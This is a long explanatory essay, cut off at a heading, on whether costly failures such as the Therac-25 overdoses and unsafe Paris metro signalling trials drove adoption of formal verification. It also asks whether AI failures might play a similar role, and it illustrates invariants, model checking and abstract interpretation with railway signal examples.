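# Costly failures as triggers for adopting formal methods, and whether AI failures will play that role

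## What formal methods are, and how to tell whether a failure led to their use

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a computer system must do and checking that it does so. Work on them goes back to the 1960s, and engineers now apply them to systems such as computer chips, railway signalling and aircraft software. A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. The most demanding use of formal methods is formal verification, which means proving that a design or program meets its specification in every case the mathematical model covers. These proofs take time and scarce skills, and most developers rely on testing instead.

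Some industries pay for proof anyway, and a familiar explanation is that they learned from disasters. The usual examples are the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor, the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the theft from the DAO (an investment fund that ran as a program on a blockchain) and a number of railway accidents. If the explanation is right, a bad enough failure of an AI system might lead AI developers to use proof too. To judge that, we need to know what a proof can establish and how to tell a failure that led to the use of proof from one that merely came before it.

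### Two signals and one rule

Suppose trains can enter a single stretch of track from either end. Signal A guards one end and signal B the other, and each shows red or green. That gives four states:

- A red, B red
- A green, B red
- A red, B green
- A green, B green

The last state is forbidden because it lets two trains onto the same track in opposite directions. So the specification is a single rule: at every moment, A is red or B is red. Real railways enforce many rules like this through an interlocking, the system that controls signals and movable track. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes the interlocking's job as making sure that no signal to proceed appears before the route beyond it is safe.

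Suppose a first draft of the controller starts with both signals at red and lets either signal change at any time, from red to green or from green to red. An engineer tests the draft by turning A green, then red, then B green, then red. The test passes, because the rule has held throughout. It has covered all four kinds of change and all three permitted states, but the controller is still dangerous because it can turn one signal green while the other is green.

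To prove the rule, the engineer has to consider every change from every permitted state in which it can happen:

| Change | Before → after | Does the rule still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A turns green | both red → only A green | yes |
| A turns green | only B green → both green | no |
| A turns red | only A green → both red | yes |
| B turns green | both red → only B green | yes |
| B turns green | only A green → both green | no |
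| B turns red | only B green → both red | yes |

The fix is to let a signal turn green only if the other is red, which removes the two bad rows. The controller starts in a permitted state, and every remaining change from a permitted state leads to a permitted state, so it can never reach the forbidden one, however long it runs and whatever order the requests arrive in. Engineers call a rule that always holds in this way an invariant.

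A test gives evidence only about the runs somebody tried, while a proof covers all inputs within its scope. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026), on a project to verify the core code that ships with the programming language Rust, makes the same distinction between testing and verification. A tester could try every combination of red and green for two signals, but forty signals have about a trillion combinations.

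### Three ways of doing the check

DO-333, the aviation industry's guidance on formal methods, sorts the techniques into theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation (Moy and Ledinot 2013, *Testing or Formal Verification*). All three can be applied to the same system, as engineers at Rockwell Collins did with an aircraft flight guidance system for NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*. The two signals can also be used to illustrate all three.

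Theorem proving means building a proof of correctness, often with human guidance, that a computer checks. Software first breaks the task into proof obligations, which are single statements that must each be proved before the system counts as verified. The controller has one for the starting state and one for each of the four kinds of change. For "A turns green" in the repaired controller, the obligation is to show that if the rule held before the change and B is red, as the change requires, then the rule still holds when A is green. It does, because B is still red. In the draft controller, the change doesn't require B to be red, so no proof exists.

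Designers often discover that something is missing through a failed proof of this kind. The textbook chapter *Controlling Cars on a Bridge* works through a similar example, in which two traffic lights guard a one-way bridge between the mainland and an island. Two of its proofs get stuck on having to show that 1 = 0, because nobody had written down the obvious rule that both lights cannot be green at once. The chapter adds the rule and then has to change the controller too, so that turning one light green turns the other red. The chapter writes the number of cars allowed on the island and bridge as a symbol, *d*, so its proofs hold for every positive value of *d*, which listing states could not establish.

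Model checking automatically searches all the states a model can reach for a violation of a property. The program starts with both signals red, follows every possible change, records each new state, and stops when it finds no more. The engineer writes the property as a formula, in this case G ¬(A green ∧ B green), where G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Given the draft controller, the program finds the forbidden state after two changes and prints the path to it, called a counterexample: B turns green, then A turns green. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), who won the Turing Award for inventing model checking, remark in their award lecture, *Model Checking*, that some people use model checkers only for their counterexamples. The tutorial in the Rodin Handbook's *Building the Model* lets the reader try both techniques on one model, with a light for cars and a light for pedestrians.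 Two of the model's four proof obligations fail at first, and a model checker then shows the steps that lead to both lights showing "go".

Exhaustive search is difficult because the number of states doubles with every added signal. Twenty signals give about a million states, roughly the size for which Clarke and colleagues thought plain enumeration might suffice. For larger systems, model checkers need compact ways to represent large sets of states together, or a simplified model that leaves out detail.

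Abstract interpretation analyses a program without running it, by computing a set that includes every value the program can produce and possibly others. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, contrasts it with testing, which covers a subset of the possible executions, whereas the analysis covers a superset. If the superset contains nothing forbidden, neither does the real program. For the signals, red can be written as 0 and green as 1. A crude analysis that records only the range of each signal separately finds that A and B each lie between 0 and 1. That is true, but it allows both to be 1, so the analysis raises a false alarm about a state that the repaired controller can never reach. A finer analysis also records that A + B is at most 1, which excludes the forbidden state and proves the rule. Cousot points out that no fully automatic analysis can avoid false alarms for all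 programs, because no algorithm can answer every question about what programs do. In practice the technique works best on errors that are the same in any program, such as a number too large for the memory set aside for it, because the engineer doesn't have to write a specification.

### What a proof leaves open

Two trains can still collide even though the repaired controller has been proved correct. Suppose signal A turns green, a train enters, and signal A turns red. Signal B then turns green, and a second train enters from the other end while the first is still on the track. The signals are never green at the same time, so the controller meets its specification. The specification is wrong because it should also require the track to be clear before a signal turns green. It is also too weak because a controller that keeps both signals red forever would satisfy it.

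A mistake like this survived the proofs in *The Prover Is the Judge*, for which Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify a collection of security software. The proof tool discharged 49,280 obligations. In the component for the secure connection protocol SSH, however, the agent had swapped two fields in the recipe for deriving keys. The proof still passed because nobody had stated the order of the fields as a property to prove, and the error was found only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with somebody else's implementation. Moy and Ledinot note that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements, so people have to review the list of requirements by hand. A specification can also be wrong because an organisation, faced with a failed proof shortly before a release, weakened it until the proof passed instead of fixing the code. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026)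 warns that this weakening is hard to spot because it looks like engineering judgement.

A second gap lies in the assumptions about the environment. The example assumes that drivers stop at red. The bridge chapter lists the same assumption among its requirements and states that the controller has no guarantee outside its assumptions. Ter Beek and colleagues call this a critical limitation of proofs about software alone, because a train control program can be provably correct and still malfunction if its designers misjudged the hardware or the people around it.

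A proof can also miss faults in things the model leaves out. The model of the two signals contains no lamps, so it has no state in which a lamp sticks at green. It also lets only one signal change at a time. If each signal has its own computer, both may read the other as red at the same instant and both turn green. Most proofs also leave out the compiler that turns the program into machine code. The proof tools are software too, and they have bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a campaign of random testing that led to fifty fixes in one widely used analysis tool. Checking the tools with other tools helps, but *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) points out that those other tools must then be trusted instead.

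The best evidence on how much these gaps matter comes from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating many servers and found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in the verification tools, and eleven in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. One server crashed because its designers had assumed that a message always arrives in one piece. In more than eight months of looking, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although mature unverified systems have plenty of protocol bugs. The systems were research prototypes and the numbers are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if proofs prevent bugs only in the parts of a system they cover.

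### Cost, attributability and irrecoverability

If the draft controller went into service and two trains collided, would the railway start proving its controllers correct? Three features of the accident seem likely to matter, and each combines two things that can occur separately.

The total cost of the collision is everything that anyone loses by it, but the firm that decides whether to verify the controller will weigh only its own share against the price of a proof. That share may be small. Passengers, insurers and the railway might bear nearly all of the loss, while the firm that wrote the controller loses a maintenance contract. *Software Is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that software failures cost the United States 1.56 trillion dollars in 2022. A chapter arguing for verification was still needed, which suggests that a huge cost spread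 over everybody persuades few organizations to pay for verification.

Attributability is how surely and publicly people can trace a failure to a specific fault and to a responsible party. They can do one without the other. Investigators might find the exact condition missing from a railway controller but never settle whether to blame the programmers or the railway that wrote the requirements. Or everyone might agree that the supplier is responsible for a crash, even though nobody can reproduce what went wrong. Engineers who know the fault know what a proof would have to cover, and a responsible party can be made to pay for that proof.

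Irrecoverability is the extent to which the loss cannot be undone or the faulty product cannot be repaired once in use. A death cannot be undone, even if an engineer can add the missing condition to the controller the same night. If the controller were etched into chips in a thousand signal boxes, the supplier would have to replace every chip, even if the fault had never delayed a train. An unrepairable product gives its maker a reason to get the design right before release, but an unrecoverable loss may not if the maker can patch the product and carry on.

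### Starting, speeding up and justifying

The outcome to look for is lasting verification investment, meaning that the organisation or sector where the failure happened still funds formal proof and uses it routinely about ten years later. A single proof of the repaired controller would not count, nor would an inquiry's recommendation or more extensive testing. The ten-year figure is somewhat arbitrary, but by then budgets have turned over and most of the people who remember the accident have moved on, so any proof work that remains is sustained by something other than shock. One drawback is that the test cannot yet be applied to recent failures.

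Even where the investment lasts, the failure may have had little to do with it. A failure starts adoption if the organisation did no proof work before and took it up in response. It speeds up adoption if engineers, tools or contracts were already in place and the failure brought them money or authority. Sometimes people cite a failure afterwards to justify work that they began for other reasons, or that they want others to begin. We can tell these cases apart mostly by dates. If a railway hired its proof engineers two years before a collision, the collision did not start the proof work, even if the engineers later say it did. It is harder to tell whether a failure sped up adoption or had no effect, because that requires guessing how fast the work would have gone without it.

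Writers often openly cite past failures to justify formal methods. *Introduction* (Miné, 2020), the first lecture of a university course on verification, begins with a list of deadly and expensive software failures under the heading "Motivation". Bernardi and colleagues state that the costs of past failures justify research on verification and its use. This argument is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that failures led to the use of formal methods, because a failure can be an excellent reason for proof without having caused anybody to adopt it.

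It also affects which failures people remember. Advocates of verification retell the accidents that suit their case and have little reason to mention an equally costly failure after which nothing changed. A handful of famous cases therefore cannot show how often failures lead people to use proof, and cannot easily show which features of a failure matter. If every case was expensive, comparing them cannot show whether expense made a difference, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of six quantities. The comparison also needs failures that changed little and cases where people adopted proof without a prior disaster.

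Successes of that last kind are hard to see. When verification finds a bug and engineers fix it, the failure never happens, so there is hardly any consequence to measure, as Bernardi and colleagues observe. Verification can also succeed without finding a bug. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes an effort that has uncovered no previously unknown memory safety vulnerability. The effort's main product is a guarantee that certain kinds of error cannot occur in the functions verified so far.

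## Therac-25, 1985 to 1987: deaths that led to process rules

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines in Canadian and American hospitals in the 1980s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner compiled from court papers, regulators' files and letters between AECL and the hospitals.

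The Therac-25 used one electron beam for two kinds of treatment. For electron treatment the beam was weak, and magnets spread it over the area to be treated. For X-ray treatment it was about a hundred times stronger, because the beam struck a metal target and a flattener then absorbed much of the radiation while evening it out. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position held a mirror and a lamp for aiming, and nothing there weakened or spread the beam. At X-ray strength, the beam was safe only when the target and flattener were in place.

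On the previous model, the Therac-20, hardware interlocks blocked the beam if the turntable was in the wrong place. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, much of it reused from the Therac-20. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) attributes the omission to expense. The Therac-20 had at least one of the same software faults, but on that machine the fault only blew fuses.

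### Six overdoses

| Date | Hospital | Outcome for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | severe hip damage; died of cancer that November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | burns in a striped pattern; survived |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | died of the overdose five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | died of the overdose three weeks later |
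| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | already terminally ill; died of complications in April |

A normal single treatment was about 200 rads. Where anyone could estimate the overdoses, they ran from roughly 8,000 to 25,000.

AECL took almost a year to accept that its software was at fault. After the first accident, the Marietta hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it, and the company answered that it could not. After the second, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the problem, guessed that a switch had misreported the turntable's position, and changed the switch and the related software. AECL then claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. When staff in Yakima wrote to the company about their patient's burns, it replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused them.

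The company's 1983 safety analysis gave the event "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of four in a billion and left out programming errors. In *The Therac-25*, which revisits the case thirty years later, Leveson (2017) writes that in every software accident she has investigated or read about, somebody had used a similar risk assessment to show that the accident couldn't happen.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, moved the cursor up and changed the letter to "e". When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed. She resumed the treatment, and the machine fired again. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested that the patient had suffered an electric shock. The hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine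 back into service. Four days later the same operator made the same correction and got the same message, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator to repeat what she had done until they could produce the malfunction at will, which required typing fast. AECL reproduced it only after Hager explained this. He had an advantage over AECL's engineers in tracing the fault because he could ask the operator to show him what she had done.

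### The two faults

The Tyler accidents came from a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order:

1. The operator types "x" by mistake and fills in the rest of the form. The cursor reaches the bottom of the screen, and the software marks data entry as complete.
2. One routine reads the mode, chooses beam settings for X-rays and begins to set a group of magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
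3. Within those eight seconds the operator goes back, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom of the screen.
4. A second routine reads the corrected mode and turns the turntable to the electron position.
5. The first routine is supposed to look for edits while it works, but because of a misplaced instruction it stops looking once it has set the first magnet. It finishes with the X-ray settings.

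The operator then fired a beam at X-ray strength through equipment meant for electrons. The software would have handled the correction properly if the operator had made it after the eight seconds were up. Experienced operators, who typed faster, were therefore more likely to trigger the fault.

A different fault caused the last Yakima accident. While the machine was being set up for each treatment, a routine ran repeatedly, adding one to a counter on each pass. If the counter was not zero, the software checked the turntable's position. The counter occupied one byte, which holds 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to zero, and the software skipped the check on every 256th pass. In January 1987, the operator pressed the "set" button during one of those passes while the turntable was still in the aiming position, and the beam came on at full strength. AECL corrected the fault by setting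 the counter to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding to it.

Investigators never confirmed which fault, if either, lay behind the first three overdoses.

### What a proof would have caught

The counter is the easy case for proof. If *c* is its value, each pass replaces *c* with (*c* + 1) mod 256, and the position check happens only if the result isn't zero. A proof would have to show that the result is never zero, which is false when *c* = 255. Abstract interpretation could have flagged the line without a specification if the analysis treated running past 255 as an error. To find the bug, a tester would have had to press a button during the one pass in 256 that produces zero, while the turntable was in the wrong position.

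The property to prove for the race condition is that the beam settings and the turntable belong to the same mode whenever the beam fires. A model checker should find the fatal order of events, but only if the model lets the operator make corrections. Meira-Góes and colleagues modelled the Therac-25 as three small machines (terminal, beam and turntable), together with a nurse who chooses a mode, presses enter, waits for "beam ready" and fires. With this nurse, who makes no corrections, the model satisfied their safety property that an X-ray beam never fires unless the flattener is in place.

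They then computed which departures from the nurse's routine each machine could tolerate. The Therac-25 remained safe if the nurse pressed enter repeatedly, but not if the nurse chose electrons, pressed the up arrow and switched to X-rays, because the beam could fire before the flattener arrived. The Therac-20's interlocks kept it safe in both cases. When the researchers changed the terminal software to ignore all keys until the turntable was in position, the Therac-25 became as robust as the Therac-20. The model is a simplification, and in the Tyler accident the switch was from X-rays to electrons. Still, the result implies that AECL could have sold the same machine with a proof that its software was safe, if the proof assumed that nurses never correct a mistake.

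Leveson argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, as with Ariane 5 in 1996, rather than from code that fails to meet them. Checking code against its requirements would therefore miss most of the danger, and she thinks safety standards concentrate on such checks mainly because plenty of methods exist for doing them. She wants engineers to identify the hazards first and design the whole system so that no single error can kill. Her favourite example is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963 and accepts only verifiable evidence, not estimated probabilities. The Navy had been losing a submarine about every three years, but in the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered.

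Leveson gives no count to support "nearly all", and the one large set of figures from medical devices seems to contradict her. Wallace and Kuhn (1999), in *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data*, classified 342 software faults that had led to recalls. They attributed 43% to logic, 24% to calculation and only 4% to requirements. However, the recall notices seldom included the source of a problem. When a device mishandled two simultaneous events, Wallace and Kuhn usually recorded a logic fault, even though the developers might never have specified what should happen. None of the recalls involved a death or serious injury, so they may be a different kind of failure from the accidents Leveson has in mind.

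The Therac-25 fits both views. The race and the counter were plain coding errors that a proof could have exposed. But AECL corrected the race in 1986, and the counter contributed to a man's death in 1987, as Leveson would expect from repairing one bug at a time. A proof about the data-entry routine alone would have missed the counter error. A proof that the beam never fires with the turntable in the wrong place would have covered both errors, but someone would first have had to recognise that this was the rule to prove. Anyone who had recognised it could also have put the interlocks back, which would have been simpler and would have protected against other faults too. Hardware and hazard analysis were the more obvious things for a regulator to demand in 1987.

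### Rules that leave the method open

AECL's first remedy, in April 1986, was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and cover the switch with tape. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found this inadequate, declared the machine defective and required a corrective action plan. *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011) quotes a complaint in an FDA memo that AECL seemed to have no documented software specification and no test plan. AECL and the FDA were still negotiating the corrective action plan when the last patient received his overdose. In February 1987 the American and Canadian regulators advised hospitals to stop routine use, and that summer AECL completed the fifth revision of the plan. It added a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after one abnormal pulse, an independent reading of the turntable's position, an interlock between the magnets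 and the flattener, clearer error messages and more testing, but no formal proof of the software.

Wider rules came later, and their link to the Therac-25 is looser than people often suggest. In 1990 Congress gave the FDA power to regulate how companies design devices, and the FDA used that power in its 1996 quality system regulation. The regulation required manufacturers to plan and review a design, verify that it met its stated requirements and validate that it met users' needs, including "software validation and risk analysis, where appropriate". The FDA justified these design controls mainly with recall statistics. It had found that about 44% of the quality problems behind recalls in the 1980s originated in the design. The Therac-25 was the best-known example of a problem the FDA had also found in its own records, so the accidents probably sped up the rules more than they prompted them.

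IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, followed in 2006. It grades software from class A, where a failure can't injure anyone, to class C, where it could kill or seriously injure. For class C, the criteria for accepting a unit of code must cover matters such as the order of events, memory overflows and boundary values where these apply. These criteria cover both kinds of Therac-25 fault, but the manufacturer chooses how to check for them. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) find that, in usual practice, all the standard's steps rely on running the software and observing the results. They present proof as an optional addition. On a point related to Leveson's complaint, Fu notes that IEC 62304 governs how companies develop software but not the content of the requirements, where many of the flaws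 begin.

None of these rules requires formal verification. Leveson called the FDA's first response impressive but its follow-through weak, with more effort going into reporting accidents than preventing them. She doesn't want standards to name particular techniques, though, because a standard can take a decade to update.

### Recalls since

Wallace and Kuhn report that software was involved in 165 of 2,792 recalls for quality problems, or 6%, in the fiscal years 1983 to 1991. Fu gives 11.3% for 1999 to 2005, and counts 537 recalls of software-based devices between 2002 and 2010, affecting more than 1.5 million devices. These figures establish only that software faults continued to reach patients in large numbers under rules that relied on process and testing. They don't show that the rules failed, because software spread into far more products over the same period, and by 2006 more than half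 of the medical devices on the American market involved it. A stricter regulator may also prompt more recalls.

The FDA's guidance *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports that, of 242 software recalls between 1992 and 1998, 79% came from defects that manufacturers had introduced while changing software already on sale. A proof made before release would not have helped with those defects unless the manufacturer repeated the affected parts of the proof after each change.

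### One machine in Seattle, and some pumps

The most sustained exception is a neutron therapy machine at the University of Washington, which has treated patients since 1984. Its staff write their own control software, and they used Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, to write the design for the version that went into use in 1999. *Modelling, Checking and Implementing a Control Program for a Radiation Therapy Machine* (Jacky and Patrick) states the central requirement as BeamOn ⇒ SafeTreatment. This rule, of a kind that AECL lacked, means that the beam can be on only if the machine's actual settings are physically safe and match a prescription that the operator has selected and approved.

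They couldn't prove the requirement because the model checkers of the 1990s could follow long sequences of simple states or examine single operations on complicated data, but the proof needed both, and real numbers as well. So they used pencil and paper to analyse a small part of the design, corresponding to 331 of about 6,000 lines of code. They found two missing operations and a condition in the wrong place. A model checker, given a simplified version, found the same errors and no new ones. As at Tyler, much of the benefit came from somebody working out exactly what the program did.

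In *EPICS-Based Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine*, Jacky describes carrying the Z specification over to a replacement program in 2013. The staff also kept a design in which hardware can always turn off the beam if the computers fail. The hardware, the testing and a careful staff would all have helped prevent accidents, so it is hard to say how much Z contributed to three decades without a serious one. Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues (2016) were the first to check the whole requirement automatically, by combining a model of the system with several purpose-built tools in *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers*.

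Their work found faults in the new software. One comparison of angles treated any two positions equally far from 180 degrees as the same, so a machine at 200 degrees would satisfy a prescription for 160. The engineers had already noticed this fault in an early production run, but told the researchers only that there was a bug involving the angle. The verifier produced an example of it without further help. The work also revealed that part of the program worked only because of a bug in the underlying software, so installing a corrected version could have stopped the beam from shutting off. The engineers had not known this. The proofs covered the control program, but for much of the hardware the argument relied on experts' written assurances.

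Little of this spread. The machine is one of three of its kind in the United States, and few hospitals write their own control software. *Toward a Dependability Case Language and Workflow for a Radiation Therapy System* (Ernst, Grossman and colleagues) notes that only a tiny fraction of mainstream research on programming languages had recently dealt with safety-critical systems. Elsewhere, *Specification and Verification of Radiation Therapy System with Respiratory Compensation using Uppaal* (Krilavičius, Wan and colleagues, 2012) models a system that compensates for a patient's breathing. *Significant acceleration of development by automating quality assurance* (Fernandez Carmona, Eichin and colleagues, 2018) describes the use of a formal language on the safety system of a proton therapy centre at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, where it was used not for proof but to automate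 tests that had taken two weeks per treatment area.

Failures of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, brought the FDA closer to formal methods. Fu lists one pump that registered a single key press twice and read 20 millilitres as 200, and another that shut down because of a buffer overflow, after which the patient suffered brain death. In 2010, after about 56,000 reports of pump problems in five years, the FDA offered to run static analysis on manufacturers' code and backed work at the University of Pennsylvania on a generic pump model that researchers could verify. Later guidance asked pump makers for a structured safety argument, but they could support it with tests. *Safety analysis of software components of a dialysis machine using model checking*, by Harrison, Drinnan and colleagues, describes the use of model checking on an actual product, the controller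 of a new dialysis machine for children, as part of the risk analysis.

Fu concluded in 2011 that device makers lagged behind aviation in using well-known techniques, and recommended formal specifications wherever possible. Malhotra and colleagues were still making much the same case in September 2026. Some of them work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in finding shortcomings, but their account of the industry matches Fu's. One contributor, Heena Purkait, a project manager at the dialysis company Fresenius Medical Care, writes that the harder part of the job is persuading people who are responsible for delivery dates, not defects, to accept the change.

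## Railway signalling since 1988: proof demanded by the buyer, and the incidents that followed

Companies that build railway signalling also have delivery deadlines, but in Paris their customer, RATP, wanted proof and was ready to pay for it. RATP is the public company that runs the city's metro and part of its suburban rail network. It has used formal proof since the late 1980s, and it did not start because of an accident.

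### Faults found in trials

SACEM is an automatic train protection system, which monitors a train's speed and brakes if the train goes too fast. It was the first signalling system on French railways in which software played a major part in safety. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, describe it from the perspective of the supplier, GEC-Alsthom. SACEM was meant to cut the interval between trains on line A of the RER, the Paris suburban network, from 2.5 minutes to 2, which raises the line's capacity from 24 trains an hour to 30. Ter Beek and colleagues report that SACEM spared Paris from building an additional line, which saved an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars. The saving came from SACEM rather than from the proof, but RATP could have it only if the software was safe enough to put into service.

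According to *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), SACEM behaved unsafely in on-site trials after the validation stage had ended. A few software experts then attempted a formal proof without any tools, which let RATP fix safety faults that the test campaigns had not revealed. Bonvoisin headed the RATP division responsible for reliability and safety.

The supplier's account is different. Dehbonei and Mejia write that validation itself consisted of a proof, in a style devised by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. For each piece of code, engineers write down what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards, and prove that the first guarantees the second. The certification authorities asked for a further check on the "afterwards" statements, since proving that code achieves the wrong result is of little use. Engineers therefore wrote a formal specification of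 the finished code using the B method, a new technique from Jean-Raymond Abrial, and derived statements from it that were more complete than the originals.

The accounts disagree about whether unsafe trials or cautious authorities prompted the extra work, and both may have done so. They agree that much of the formal work came after the software already existed. SACEM went into service in 1988 or 1989 (ter Beek and colleagues give both dates), and Bonvoisin reports no unsafe behaviour in the 26 years that followed. The faults did almost no harm compared with the Therac-25 accidents. But RATP's engineers had seen which faults testing missed, and RATP was also the buyer of the next system.

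### From one invariant to a driverless metro

The B method divides software into modules. Each has variables, operations that change them, and an invariant that must hold before and after every operation. Dehbonei and Mejia give this example, in which ⇒ means "implies":

speed > limit ⇒ brake = TRUE

Whenever the train exceeds the current limit, the emergency brake must be on. Suppose that one operation records a new limit sent from the track. If *s* is the train's speed, *m* the old limit, *m*′ the new one and *b* the state of the brake, the proof obligation for this operation is:

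given (*s* > *m* ⇒ *b* = TRUE), show that (*s* > *m*′ ⇒ *b* = TRUE)

The obligation can't be proved. A train doing 70 km/h under a limit of 80, with its brake off, satisfies the invariant, but if the limit then changes to 60, the train is speeding with its brake still off. The designer has to make the operation that changes the limit also apply the brake whenever *s* > *m*′, and then the obligation is easy to prove.

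This first model is abstract. It may use a mathematical set, which ordinary programming languages don't offer, or leave open which of two actions comes first. Engineers make it concrete in steps called refinements, for instance by replacing the set with a list and fixing the order of the actions. Each refinement brings new proof obligations, and proving them shows that the more detailed version still does what the earlier one specified. The final version is close enough to a program for a tool to translate it into Ada, a language common in safety-critical work, so the proofs connect the original safety rule to the code.

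GEC-Alsthom used B for the software that makes decisions in its systems, and conventional methods for the small operating system beneath it. The systems still had to be tested against the customer's requirements. The company had learned from SACEM that B was impractical without software to generate and discharge the proof obligations, so it built its own tools. By 1994 it had used them for two train protection systems and an interlocking, the largest of which had about 19,000 lines of Ada.

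RATP planned a larger use of B for Line 14 of the metro, which would have no drivers. In 1993 it paid to turn the tools for B into an industrial product, Atelier B, and in 1995 it required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use B for the line's train protection software. According to ter Beek and colleagues, Matra's engineers wrote over 115,000 lines of B, which generated 27,800 proof obligations. The tools proved more than 90% of these automatically and left 8.1%, or roughly 2,250, for people to prove by hand. The engineers ran no tests on individual pieces of the safety-critical code (unit tests), but they did test the assembled system. A later project for the shuttle at Roissy airport had 43,610 obligations, of which people had to prove only 3.3%.

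Line 14 opened in 1998, and Bonvoisin writes that by 2016 its software had never needed modification. He was judging his own employer's policy, and nobody built the same system with ordinary testing for comparison. Still, the record is remarkable for software of that size.

### When the buyer could no longer name the method

RATP began to renew its older metro lines in the early 2000s. Only two signalling suppliers, Alstom and Siemens (which had taken over Matra's business), used B at the time, and European procurement law required fair competition for public contracts, so RATP could no longer insist on B. Its tenders asked instead for B or another method with "an equivalent proving capacity", which the bidder had to demonstrate. But some suppliers offered semi-formal methods, which use mathematical models to check designs and generate code but don't prove anything about them.

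RATP responded by obtaining a set of tools for its suppliers called Prover Certifier, which could prove properties of software already written by other means. It gave them to Ansaldo for the Line 3 zone controller, the trackside computer that tracks trains and sets how far each may go, and to Thales for the interlockings on four other lines. From 2010 RATP also did such proofs itself, with a method called PERF, independently of its suppliers' checks. Bonvoisin says that each time RATP used PERF, it found unsafe bugs that validation had missed, early enough to fix them before the system went into service.

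The first use of PERF on a project cost about as much as conventional validation, largely because RATP had to adapt its tools to the supplier's way of working. Later changes to the software were much cheaper to check. Overall, RATP found that replacing validation tests with proof cut the validation workload by roughly 25%.

Railways have used proof for more than the ten years that would make it a lasting investment, and its use has spread well beyond Paris. Ter Beek and colleagues list RATP, the French national railway SNCF, Alstom and Siemens as routine users of model checking for interlockings. Alstom's Urbalis 400 system, developed with B, runs on more than 100 lines worldwide. Siemens also used B for the Canarsie line of the New York subway, and its team concluded that the whole development cost less than a conventional one. The pressure at RATP came from the customer, which had the money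 and skills to look for faults and kept finding them before they could affect passengers.

### What the standards require

The first edition of EN 50128, the European standard for railway control software, appeared in 2001, three years after Line 14 opened. It therefore cannot have started RATP's policy, although many accounts give European standards much of the credit. Bonvoisin thinks the standard even made the policy harder to enforce, because it legitimized processes that relied entirely on tests.

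Ter Beek and colleagues describe formal methods as mandatory under EN 50128 for software at the highest safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade how reliable a safety function must be from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Bonvoisin, whose company had to write tenders under the standard, says that it only highly recommended them at levels 3 and 4. Ter Beek and colleagues also write that its successor, EN 50716, strongly recommends formal proof at all four levels, for which they cite a software vendor's blog. The standard's own text, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), issued by the European committee for electrotechnical standards, doesn't support that:

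| Technique in EN 50716 | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a software component | recommended | highly recommended |
| Static analysis of a component, without running it | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Running and testing a component | highly recommended | mandatory |
| Formal methods as a form of modelling | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Formal proof of configuration data | no recommendation | highly recommended |
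| AI and machine learning in the software's architecture | not recommended | not recommended |

The fourth row may explain the confusion. It covers formal methods at every level, but they are on the same list as data flow diagrams, decision tables and other ways of describing a design. A supplier needs to choose only one of the highly recommended items.

"Highly recommended" means that a supplier who doesn't use a technique must write down why it chose an alternative. For components at levels 3 and 4, CENELEC approves two combinations of techniques. Both include testing and a measure of how much code the tests cover. One adds formal proof, and the other adds static analysis, a category that includes design reviews. An independent assessor has to accept either combination if the supplier has applied it correctly, so a supplier can build an interlocking at the strictest level without formal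 proof. If it wants to leave out component tests, as on Line 14, it has to persuade the assessor to accept a different set of techniques.

The rules for configuration data, such as track layouts and speed limits, are similar. Proof is highly recommended at levels 3 and 4, but neither approved combination includes it.

Suppliers could keep using EN 50128 until 30 October 2026, according to OVE (2024), the Austrian electrotechnical association. A planned amendment to CENELEC's *Railway Applications* would clarify that the advice against AI concerns the architecture of safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

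### Two collisions and two near misses

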